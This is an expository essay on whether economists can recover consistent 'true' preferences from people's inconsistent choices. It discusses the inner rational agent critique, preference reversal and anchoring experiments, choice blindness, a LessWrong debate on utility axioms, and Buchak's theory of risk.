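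Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that purifying inconsistent preferences treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent ranks everything consistently, but the shell distorts that ranking through inattention, ignorance or weakness of will. Psychologists have found no such agent, and economists who rely on one don't explain how it would arrive at its ranking. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect reflective thinking, an obvious candidate for the role, to rank everything unaided, because it probably evolved to help older, automatic processes with problems they couldn't handle.

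Their main example takes place in a cafeteria, where Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is displayed more prominently, even if it costs slightly more. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's true preference, so she needs to know what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly.

Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If he concluded that the fruit was better overall, he could easily resist the cake. But suppose the facts and his concerns don't settle how much enjoyment is worth giving up for better health. He still feels drawn to whichever food is at the front, as Joe does, and he makes no error of reasoning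 if he takes it, so his choices can depend on the display as much as Joe's do.

If rationality required a ranking of the two foods, SuperReasoner could make one up, but the director couldn't know which one he would choose and would have no reason to attribute it to Joe. The threat of a money pump doesn't force him to have a ranking, because a person who refuses every exchange can't be pumped, even though she ends up with whatever she was given.

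The example assumes that Joe's reasons leave the choice open, so it doesn't prove that he has no ranking, but it does show that inconsistency alone doesn't establish a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices have a right answer. A household that pays more than it has to for the same electricity has made a mistake, because everyone can agree that the cheaper tariff is better. But in a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

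### Correcting a patient's answers

The same objection applies to methods that use a model of people's mistakes. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed one for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has answered a survey about medical gambles, but her answers violate expected utility theory. The doctor fits prospect theory to them, in which each probability p can have a different weight, w(p), in her decisions. He then keeps her utilities but replaces each w(p) with p.

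If the patient shows the Allais pattern, prospect theory can explain it by the way she weights chances of winning at least $1 million. Option B lowers that chance from 100% to 99%, and option D lowers it from 11% to 10%. With the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains in 1992,

w(1) − w(0.99) ≈ 0.088

w(0.11) − w(0.10) ≈ 0.009

so losing the last percentage point of certainty matters about ten times as much as losing the other. The doctor's correction sets both differences to 0.01.

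Infante and colleagues ask what error this corrects. The patient knows that option B has a 1% chance of nothing, because the question told her so. Choosing as if she had the probabilities wrong doesn't mean she has them wrong. They don't object if the doctor only wants to make her answers consistent so that he can use them. An economist mapping unemployment does something similar when he assigns one address to a man with two homes. But neither should claim to have discovered something that was already there.

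### Can purification do without the inner agent?

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) agrees that there is no inner agent but denies that purification needs one. Hausman gives the example of a person who cares about her health and appearance and deeply regrets her occasional sugar binges. Her concerns show that she would rather have fruit than cake, whatever happens in her head when she gives in.

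Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer with a fuller description of Joe. He cares about his health but also about life's small pleasures, and he thinks being too strict with himself would be a fault. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted not bringing enough money for it. If the observer asks which of the two is the real Joe, the answer may also depend on where the observer asks. Infante and colleagues think there is no general reason to expect true preferences to exist, which they distinguish from the familiar complaint that such preferences are hard to discover.

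Hausman's argument still works for someone who regrets the cake everywhere except at the counter. *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) discusses cases like Joe's and offers a related defence. It bases a person's true preferences on values she has committed herself to and plans she sticks to, but it doesn't claim that every choice involves such a commitment. Joe's belief in spontaneity would make his plan to eat fruit less decisive.

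Beck offers a more general defence in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, which separates two meanings of rationality. A person is procedurally rational if she forms her attitudes by reasoning correctly, and structurally rational if her attitudes fit together, however she formed them. Infante and colleagues look for a process that would produce consistent preferences. Beck instead defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of her who is structurally rational but otherwise as similar to her as possible.

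Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes the choice is up to him. If he intends to choose cake, his attitudes are inconsistent. Replacing that intention with an intention to choose fruit would make them consistent, and requires no theory of what happens inside him. But he could also become consistent by giving up his intention to stay healthy. That also changes only one attitude, so the two consistent versions of Joe may be equally similar to the actual Joe. Beck would choose between them using other evidence, such as the fact that health is usually good for people.

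This removes the inner agent, but the purified preferences belong to someone who doesn't exist, and Beck treats them only as evidence of what would be good for the real Joe. Such evidence could be useful to the cafeteria director even if Joe never had a consistent ranking. But this is no longer recovering values he really has, and where the tie has to be broken, the answer comes partly from outside him.

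An observer can also call some choices mistakes without assuming a hidden ranking. According to a post on a London School of Economics blog, desires for things like health or tasty food are often vague, and a person may trade them off differently on different days without being wrong on any of those days. An observer should therefore call a choice a mistake only for a specific reason, such as the person having a false belief. Thoma (2020) argues that economists who accept Sugden's criticisms needn't follow him in measuring people's opportunities instead of their welfare.

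### What Joe's choices leave open

In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue that economists can't infer what is better for Joe from choices like his without relying on values of their own. They describe three such values.

| Value | What it requires | What follows for Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option can be better for a person only if he would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if he would choose it in all of them. | Either food could be better. |
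| Normative context-independence | What is better for him doesn't change with the context. | One food is not better at the front and worse at the back. |
| Consumer sovereignty | Whatever he chooses in a context is better for him in that context. | Whichever food is at the front is better. |

If Joe always chose fruit, all three could be true. Because his choice depends on the display, the last two conflict, and observing more of his choices can't settle which to keep. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude that economists should say which values they rely on and explain more carefully what counts as an error. They favour a weaker version of consumer sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy.

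They also compare a person in different contexts to a group of voters, so voting paradoxes can arise within one person, such as the majority cycle of the woman with three moods.

Some economists try to avoid the problem by adding up how much pleasure people feel from moment to moment. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev reply that a person may care more about how she remembers an experience than about how it felt at the time. Choosing between these measures would be another value judgement.

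### When people choose one gamble and put a higher price on the other

These arguments leave open how often people lack a ranking. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments suggesting that the way someone asks about a preference helps create it.

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Each student chose one bet from each pair of bets with similar average payouts, and later priced each bet separately. One bet in a pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a poor chance of a large one. Students who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did so every time they chose the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a price by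 starting from the prize and adjusting it downwards. If they don't adjust enough, the bet with the larger prize gets too high a price.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted the finding and designed their own experiments to discredit it. A typical pair from their 1979 paper was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
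| Riskier | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Paying people according to their answers didn't eliminate preference reversals. When paid, participants chose the safer bet 99 times but priced the riskier one higher in 69 of those cases (70%). They chose the riskier bet 174 times but priced the safer one higher in only 22 (13%). Without real payments, the shares were 56% and 11%, so the money, if anything, made reversals more common. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average.

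As with Oprea's price lists, careless answers could produce some of this pattern, because someone can overprice the riskier bet by far more than the safer one.

In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell whether these reversals came from people's prices or their choices. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. The experimenter asks her to choose between each bet and $4 in cash. If she takes the cash over the riskier bet, she priced that bet too high by the standard of her own choices. If she takes the riskier bet over the cash, and the cash over the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. About two thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the riskier bet alone, and only about a tenth from cycles.

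Most of these reversals are therefore compatible with a consistent ranking that shows up in choices but not in prices. This is a better result for recovery than the original experiments suggested. However, it treats choice as the standard, and Infante and colleagues object that neither choosing nor pricing is obviously an unbiased way to elicit preferences. An observer who needs to know how much more someone values one option than another can't avoid this problem by relying on a simple choice, because it shows only which option the person prefers.

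### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

The prices people are willing to pay can also be consistent with one another without reflecting any settled value. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students at MIT six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay, under rules that could require them to buy.

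The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students with higher digits offered more. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of about $56 for the keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness.

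They found a similar pattern when they paid students to listen to an unpleasant noise. They first asked some students whether they would listen to it for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The 10-cent group later asked for an average of about 40 cents, and the 50-cent group asked for about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. An economist who saw only one group's later answers would find a sensible relationship between duration and payment, and wouldn't notice that the starting sum had shifted all the prices.

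Later experiments have produced weaker results. A 2010 study of Swedish students by Oscar Bergman and colleagues again found an effect of arbitrary digits, though it was smaller among students who scored higher on a cognitive test. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little or no effect on the prices of ordinary goods and lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. So arbitrary numbers sometimes influence what people will pay, but the threefold difference for the keyboard is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

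Even the original results matter more for some kinds of recovery than for others. They cast doubt on whether the keyboard was worth $56, or $16, to any of the students, but not on whether the students preferred it to the trackball. An observer trying to decide whether a student should buy the keyboard or keep the money may find no stable answer.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Another difficulty for methods that ask people about their preferences is that people may not remember what they preferred. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

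People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something odd. Most of those who didn't notice explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a 2010 experiment, they swapped shoppers' samples of jam and tea in the same way, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In 2012, the group secretly reversed two of the moral statements on people's completed questionnaires, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed answers as their own.

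Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have slightly preferred one face, then forgotten which and trusted the experimenter. But in a later study by Johansson and colleagues, when people who had accepted a swap saw the same pair again, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. The false feedback seems to have changed what they preferred, or at least what they thought they preferred.

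The finding particularly weakens the evidence from people's explanations of their choices. Even if a person fluently defends her choice when shown it, her reasons may not explain why she made it. An observer should also check that he has recorded her choice correctly, because she may not point out a mistake. Experiments with photographs and jam are much weaker evidence about choices that people have lived with for years. For example, a woman who chose one job over another would notice if someone told her she had taken the other.

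### Learning what one likes

Plott's own explanation for the instability was that people lack practice. His discovered preference hypothesis, proposed in 1996, holds that people have consistent preferences but learn what they are through experience. People facing an unfamiliar task act on impulse or without understanding it. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect what they want. Kahneman objected that this credits people with a hidden rationality that their behaviour hasn't yet shown. But unlike the inner agent, Plott's hypothesis makes a prediction, which is that inconsistencies should become rarer as people gain experience.

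Inconsistencies in people's preferences sometimes shrink with experience. In 1996 James Cox and David Grether studied preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. When people priced the bets in repeated auctions, the usual pattern of reversals had largely disappeared by the fifth round. At a sports memorabilia show, John List gave people one of two objects of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to exchange it for the other. If owning an object didn't affect their preferences, about half should have accepted. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did, compared with nearly half of professional dealers.

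Everyday shopping is also fairly consistent. In 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum examined two years of grocery purchases by nearly 500 American households. Many households made purchases that contradicted each other, but someone exploiting a typical contradiction could have gained only about 6% of what the household spent on the purchases involved.

Consistency after practice doesn't prove that people discovered a ranking they already had. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden ran repeated auctions in 2003 and found that people moved their bids towards the previous round's price, although that price gave them no information about what the item was worth to them. They called this shaping. A family that has bought the same cereal for ten years will also look consistent, even if it first bought the brand because of a special offer.

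An experimenter could test whether people discover their values through experience or have them shaped by it by giving people different starting points. Suppose one group first sees a bet priced at $2 and another sees it priced at $8, and both then play it many times. If both groups end up pricing the bet at around $4, they have probably discovered what it is worth to them. If one group settles at $3 and the other at $6, experience has made their prices consistent, but those prices still depend on where they started.

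### Where to expect a ranking, and how to find out

A consistent ranking is most plausible for familiar choices whose results a person soon experiences, such as what to have for breakfast or which route to take to work. It is also plausible when one option is better in every way she cares about, or when everyone agrees on how to judge the options, as with electricity tariffs. It is much less plausible for a choice she has never faced between goods she has never compared, such as whether to save the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda. Choices about careers and medical treatment lie in between, because they matter a great deal to people but most people make them too seldom to learn from the results.

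Within the same domain, an observer may be able to rank some of a person's options but not others. Joe might choose fresh fruit over stale cake wherever the director puts them, but have no preference between fresh fruit and fresh cake. The display would then affect his choice only in close cases, and the observer could still recover most of his ranking.

The observer can test this by measuring how much the display matters. Suppose Joe will pay up to 30 cents more for cake than for fruit when the cake is at the front, and up to 20 cents more for fruit when the fruit is. Let v be the extra amount that cake is worth to him and b the extra amount he will pay for whichever food is at the front. Then

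v + b = 30

v − b = −20

so v is 5 and b is 25. The observer might conclude that Joe really prefers cake by 5 cents and that the display distorts his choice by 25. But two equations with two unknowns would have given him an answer whatever Joe had said. He has also assumed that being at the front adds the same amount to either food, and that Joe doesn't care about it for its own sake.

To find out whether the 5 cents reflects a real preference, the observer has to use it to predict new choices. He could offer Joe the same two foods from a printed menu, with neither at the front, on several days. If Joe regularly pays about 5 cents more for cake, the observer has some evidence of a ranking that doesn't depend on the counter. If Joe pays 40 cents more for cake on one menu and 40 cents more for fruit on another with a different layout, a single preference disturbed by the food's position on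 the counter can't explain his choices.

No setting is perfectly neutral. In a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, office workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, than just after lunch, even though the delivery time was the same. Joe's choices when he is between hungry and full don't necessarily show his real values either, so the observer can only check whether Joe's ranking stays the same across many states or changes in ways that Joe himself regards as mistakes.

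Joe's inconsistent choices are the strongest evidence against an underlying ranking if he knows both foods well, understands that the display influences him, and has seen his conflicting choices side by side. If he still takes whichever food is at the front, and doesn't wish he were different, the observer should record that he has no settled preference between cake and fruit. The observer could always explain the choices by adding another bias and still assume a ranking, but should do so only if that bias also predicts choices the observer hasn't yet seen.

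## The objection that preferences come before any theory of them

If Joe doesn't wish he were different, the observer has to leave his conflicting choices as they are. Some people claim more generally that a person's preferences come first, and that a theory of rational choice has to give way whenever it conflicts with them. On this view, someone who tries to recover consistent values is correcting preferences he has no standing to correct.

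### An exchange on LessWrong

Two commenters on LessWrong argued about this objection under a post on utility functions. The post's author had claimed that a utility function must be bounded, meaning its values can't grow without limit. Suppose a gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A second gamble that pays one unit more at every step is better whatever happens, but its expected utility is also infinite, so the function can't rank it higher. The author argued that nobody's idealised preferences can treat every extra happy life as adding the same amount of value, however many there already are, because idealised preferences have to obey the axioms to avoid stupid results.

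One commenter objected by asking by what standard the results would be stupid. He said it couldn't be the person's own preferences, because the author was judging those, and he saw no reason to accept a standard from anywhere else. He didn't find it obvious that he should choose a consistent moral system that left out some of what he cared about over an inconsistent one that included all of it. Another participant said that a machine would be easier to build around consistent values, but that doesn't show the values are right.

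The objector's main opponent replied that preferences can't be inconsistent and that only stated preferences can. He imagined someone who would rather have ice cream himself than have nobody get any, would like it even better if everyone had some, and yet prefers nobody having any to everyone having some. As utilities, these preferences would be

u(nobody) < u(only me) < u(everyone) < u(nobody)

No numbers can satisfy this, so he called such preferences nonsensical. But the lack of such numbers shows only that no utility function describes the preferences. The stamp collector has preferences of the same form, and she can act on each of them as the dealer makes his offers.

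The opponent better explained why people feel conflicted. Someone torn about abortion may care about both the fetus and the woman's control of her body, and may have avoided thinking through many other considerations. This person hasn't ranked anything inconsistently. Once they think about the rest, they may find they have a clear view.

He also described a person who is asked whether it is okay to kill someone and answers "no, never". When asked about self-defence, she says killing is acceptable if there is no other option. In his view, her preferences haven't changed; her first answer was a stock phrase, and the second question made her check it. He expected that, in practice, this kind of reflection would always end in a single consistent set of preferences.

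The objector said that he had reflected and reached a different conclusion. He found transitivity obviously right, but saw good reasons to reject completeness, continuity and independence, and his preferences violated at least the last two. He had discussed the matter for years without changing his mind. If his opponent thought he should reflect more, how much more would be enough, and how could anyone check?

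### What would change either side's mind

The opponent refused to believe this without a hard example. The objector asked what kind of example would be acceptable, since the opponent could always say that the preferences in it weren't the real ones. The opponent couldn't say in advance, but he expected either to find consistent terminal values underneath the preferences or to show the objector consequences that the objector would reject.

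The objector doubted that this would help, because there is little to say to someone who insists that these really are his preferences. He wrote that preferences are generally "prior to everything else". He made an exception for higher-order preferences, which he thought needed separate treatment, and recommended Hanson's curve-fitting for them.

Another discussion on the site gives an example of the kind the opponent wanted. A man would rather chickens survived than died out, but he would let any number of them die to avoid any risk of his grandmother's death. His preferences violate continuity because he would not accept even a tiny chance of her death to save the chickens.

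Critics pointed out that almost everything he does slightly affects his grandmother's chances, so in practice he would act as if he didn't care about chickens at all. If he could save every chicken in the world with a phone call, he ought to phone his grandmother instead to check that she has taken her medicine. He answered that people can't work with such small probabilities and that most of his actions have no foreseeable effect on her.

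That answer can mean two things. If he is willing to ignore a risk of one in a billion, he no longer refuses every risk, and the questioning has changed his stated preference, as the opponent predicted. He would also have to keep track of how these risks add up, since ten million of them together carry about a one in a hundred chance. If he ignores small risks only because he can't measure them, his preference hasn't changed, but it seldom decides anything while his grandmother is alive.

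### Stated preferences as evidence

Someone who says that preferences come first may mean that people's statements are the best evidence of their values, that their values consist of those statements, or that no theory has the authority to overrule those statements. The claim about evidence is the easiest to accept, because a person usually knows more about what she wants than an observer does, and some of her preferences never show up in her choices.

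But evidence can be outweighed. People have defended choices they never made, and have put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Some statements are also better evidence than others. "Never kill" covers thousands of situations that the speaker hasn't pictured. The observer should therefore give more weight to her answer about self-defence, a situation she has pictured, even if he doesn't care whether her views are consistent.

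The objector's report does well by this standard, because he understands the axioms and has thought about them for a long time. But someone who has defended a position in public for years has reasons to keep it other than its truth. His report is strong evidence that he rejects the independence axiom, though other evidence could still outweigh it.

### Whether statements make the values

If people's values consisted of their statements, nobody could be wrong about her own values. Someone who misheard a question would briefly have different values, and a liar would acquire the values he pretended to have. Some economists hold a similar view about choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh have recently defended treating preferences as patterns of choice, at least in empirical economics. This may be enough for predicting what people will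 buy, but judging whether they chose well requires something else.

The objector doesn't seem to hold either view. He defends his preferences by saying that they have stayed the same under reflection, which he wouldn't need to do if whatever he said first were automatically right. A more plausible version is that a person's values are the preferences she would stand by after thinking about them. This allows for mistakes, and it doesn't guarantee consistency, because she may stand by two preferences that conflict. It also has the same difficulty as Giovanni's case, because what she stands by may depend on what she thought about first.

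Sometimes answering a question creates a preference, as it may for someone asked for the first time to compare the pyramids with the giant panda. Such an answer should carry little weight. Another participant in the LessWrong exchange said that nobody can prove preferences consistent without first proving that they are well defined. He suggested that badly defined preferences might feel like being unable to decide. Where that is true, there are no hidden values for the opponent to find or firm preference for the objector to defend.

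### Whether a theory can overrule a preference

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can't set a person's ends. For example, he said it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought a desire was unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief, either about whether something exists or about how to get it. Two desires can conflict without any false belief. Hume's later followers added that preferences shouldn't contradict each other, but that requirement needs its own justification. Hume therefore gives the objector more support than many of his followers do.

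However, Hume was writing about desires themselves, and he thought people often misdescribe theirs by mistaking a calm desire for a conclusion of reason. A follower of Hume can refuse to criticise what someone wants and still doubt her account of it.

People on LessWrong make a similar point with the saying that the utility function is not up for grabs, which the post's author associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It means that people shouldn't change what they want to suit their method of deciding. The author agreed but preferred to say that preferences are not up for grabs, since a utility function only encodes them. The author still required idealised preferences to be consistent. In another discussion, someone who denied having a utility function said that his lack of one wasn't up for grabs either. The saying can't settle this disagreement because it assumes there is a utility function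 to protect.

The objector is right that a person's preferences may not meet the axioms, but it is less clear whether the person should change those preferences. A common argument for changing them, offered in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is that people who break the axioms make obviously bad choices when decisions come in several stages.

This argument also answers the objector's question about what counts as stupid, because losing 30 cents for nothing is bad by the stamp collector's own preferences. The objector can accept this, because he already accepts transitivity. The argument is weaker for independence, since a resolute agent may be able to avoid the money pump.

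Another commenter objected to how the post's author used mathematics. He said that axioms can be false of the things they are meant to describe, and that several axioms that look plausible separately may be implausible together. A proof that utility must be bounded might therefore be evidence against the axioms. The author replied that, in unfamiliar situations, simple consistency conditions are more trustworthy than anyone's sense of how value grows with the number of lives. Both were weighing a general principle against a particular judgement, as people do when they look for reflective equilibrium. Either can be revised in that process, so neither preferences nor axioms always come first.

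### Buchak's theory of risk

Someone who rejects independence can still have a theory of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides expected utility theory into utilities, probabilities and a rule for combining them, and explains that each rival theory rejects at least one of the three. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the utilities and probabilities but changes the rule for combining them.

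Her rule is easiest to see if expected utility is built up from the worst outcome. With option B in the Allais choices, the chooser is sure of at least nothing, has a 99% chance of at least $1 million, and has a 10% chance of $5 million. The expected utility of B is therefore

u(0) + 0.99(u(1) − u(0)) + 0.10(u(5) − u(1))

Each improvement counts in proportion to the chance of getting it. Buchak lets people give these chances more or less weight, by replacing each probability p with a number r(p), where r(0) is 0 and r(1) is 1. The value of B becomes

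u(0) + r(0.99)(u(1) − u(0)) + r(0.10)(u(5) − u(1))

Suppose a cautious woman's r(p) is p², and her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

| Option | Expected utility | Value under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

Under expected utility theory she should choose B and D, but under Buchak's rule she prefers A and D, which is the Allais pattern. With this r, both results hold for any u(5) between 1.21 and 2.99. Lowering her chance of at least $1 million from 100% to 99% reduces the gamble's value to her by 0.0199, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces the value by only 0.0021.

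If u(5) is 2, the earlier defence of the Allais choices works only if the disappointment of losing with B would hurt her more than nine times as much as winning $1 million would help her. Under Buchak's rule, she doesn't need to expect any disappointment, so she could make the same choices for a nephew who will never learn that there was a gamble.

The arithmetic is the same as in prospect theory, but the doctor who corrected his patient's answers took the weights to be errors. Buchak thinks they reflect how much the chooser cares about the worse outcomes. The chooser's decisions can't show which interpretation is right, so an observer who corrects the weights is making a normative assumption.

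Even if Buchak is right, this woman still has utilities to recover. Her ranking of the gambles is complete and transitive, but an observer will misread it if he assumes she maximizes expected utility. Suppose she is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. He will place Bangkok 0.75 of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, but in her own utilities it is only 0.75², or about 0.56, of the way.

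The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the expected utility rule and change what the utility function covers. He points out that Richard Pettigrew showed in 2015 how to restate Buchak's model in this way. If the description of each outcome includes the risk the chooser took to get it, her preferences can satisfy independence. The opponent in the LessWrong exchange could call this the hidden consistency he was looking for, but he couldn't use it to tell her she had made a mistake, because the restatement preserves her choice of A and D.

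*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence with Euclid's fifth postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found consistent geometries without it. It argues that people who drop independence need not be irrational or open to exploitation. The comparison supports only the claim that a theory without the axiom can be consistent, so Buchak's cautious chooser still has to avoid Gustafsson's money pump for the Allais pattern.

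### Replies to the objection

People often withdraw a stated preference when someone questions them, as the person who said "never kill" did. In the experiments that showed people their conflicts, many participants changed choices that broke a rule they had accepted, though the evidence for this was weak in the case of independence. Once a person has withdrawn a preference, the objector has no reason to defend it. But an observer still isn't entitled to overrule someone else who kept her preference after hearing the same questions.

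Stated preferences can also conflict in a way that makes it impossible to act on all of them. Whichever of the three outcomes the man with the ice-cream cycle picks, he ranks another one higher, so telling him that his preferences have final authority doesn't tell him which to pick. The Allais chooser can act on both of her preferences by taking A from the first pair and D from the second. They conflict only if independence is a requirement, which is what she denies. This reply is therefore strong against cycles, but it works against the Allais pattern only when the choices form a sequence, as they do in a money pump.

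The objector has to respect higher-order preferences, because they are preferences too. He suggested, against his own view, that people might want a consistent morality because they prefer consistency. If that was their only reason, he said, they should admit it before deciding what to give up. This is a fair demand, and the axioms do have some authority over anyone who wants to obey them. But a woman who wants to be consistent and also wants to keep both A and D has a further conflict, which the principle that preferences come first doesn't resolve.

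### A hidden consistency that nothing could disprove

These replies show that people revise some of their inconsistent statements on reflection. The opponent made the much stronger claim that consistent preferences lie behind all such statements. If he treats every conflict that survives reflection as a sign that the person hasn't reflected enough, no result could count against his claim. It then can't explain why one person revises and another never does, because it fits both equally well.

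He also argued that people must have consistent utility functions because they manage to make decisions. This is true only in the trivial sense that an observer can assign 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else, as in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs. The stamp collector maximises such a function even as she pays to end up where she started, and so does someone who decides everything by tossing a coin. But the observer can write the function only after seeing what a person chose, so it can't predict their next choice.

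The opponent could make his claim testable by stating his predictions in advance. He might predict that the objector will switch from D to C after seeing the table of tickets and will still prefer C a month later. He could also list the consequences of breaking independence that he expects the objector to reject. If the objector understood the list and accepted every item, the claim would be false of the objector. It might still be true of other people, but the opponent would have to test them separately.

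The objector has a similar problem. He imagined himself refusing to change his mind whatever arguments he heard, and an observer can't learn much from a report that its author would never withdraw. He has less to prove, because he isn't offering a theory of other people's behaviour, but an observer can still check what his report implies. If he prefers A to B and D to C, he should choose that way for real money, on different days, and whether the gambles appear as a table or a list. If he regularly took C when the payment was real, he would have been wrong about his own preferences.

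### Which inconsistencies the objection protects

The objection is strongest when someone understands an axiom, breaks it for a reason she can state, and would do so again. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she wants to be fair, so she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. This breaks independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be just as good as each of them. An observer who corrected her preference would think skipping the toss made no difference, and she would be right to complain if he did so. Describing the outcomes more fully would remove the violation without changing her preference for the toss.

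The objection is also a reason not to rank two options for someone who declines to rank them herself, because an observer who does so is adding a preference of his own. It is a reason to leave violations of continuity uncorrected only if the person accepts what follows from them. The man with the grandmother may accept that he will almost never do anything for chickens, but many people would change their minds when they saw that consequence.

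The objection doesn't apply to a preference that depends on a false belief or a misread question, or to a general rule that someone drops after hearing a counterexample. It also stops applying to a cycle of preferences when the person has to choose among all the options in it. It applies only weakly to a craving that someone rejects, because her wish to be rid of it is also one of her preferences.

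The objection is least helpful when a person's preferences change over time. The impatient woman may be sincere on both day 0 and day 5, and understand her choice each time. If preferences come before any theory of them, that applies equally to both of her preferences, so the observer still has to decide which one to follow.

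## Deciding whether recovery is worth attempting

The observer doesn't always have to choose between the woman's two preferences. Working out what she values takes time, and he may get it wrong. If the conflict does her very little harm, he would do better to leave it alone.

### What inconsistency costs

Psychologists and economists often assume that inconsistency leaves people worse off. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) reviewed the evidence for this. None of the 107 articles it found on intransitive preferences and money pumps showed anyone repeatedly losing money through intransitive choices. Of the 1,036 articles it covered on preference reversals and related effects, only four had tested whether the reversals left people worse off.

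In those four experiments, the researchers traded against people's reversals. Suppose a woman chooses the safer of two bets but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A dealer can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3, so she loses $2. Most people soon learned to avoid such losses. In a 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the share of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. In one group in a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In the earliest experiment, from 1985, reversals stayed as common as before, but their average cost fell by 39%.

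These people learned because someone took their money in front of them. Outside a laboratory, a person who overpays in March and sells too cheaply in June may never connect the two. Arkes and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or found none and been unable to publish. The review also leaves out the Allais pattern. The "independence" it covers is the rule about larger and smaller menus that Sen's dinner guest broke, not the axiom about gambles.

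Consistent people don't always do better. In 2011 Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 problems, and those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't. That is a reason not to assume that inconsistency loses money, though people who earned less may have got more of what they wanted. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied beliefs instead of preferences, asking 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of a person's estimates didn't correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

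### Consistency and wealth

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), which found that Dutch households had 15% to 19% more wealth for each additional standard deviation in the consistency of the person managing their finances.

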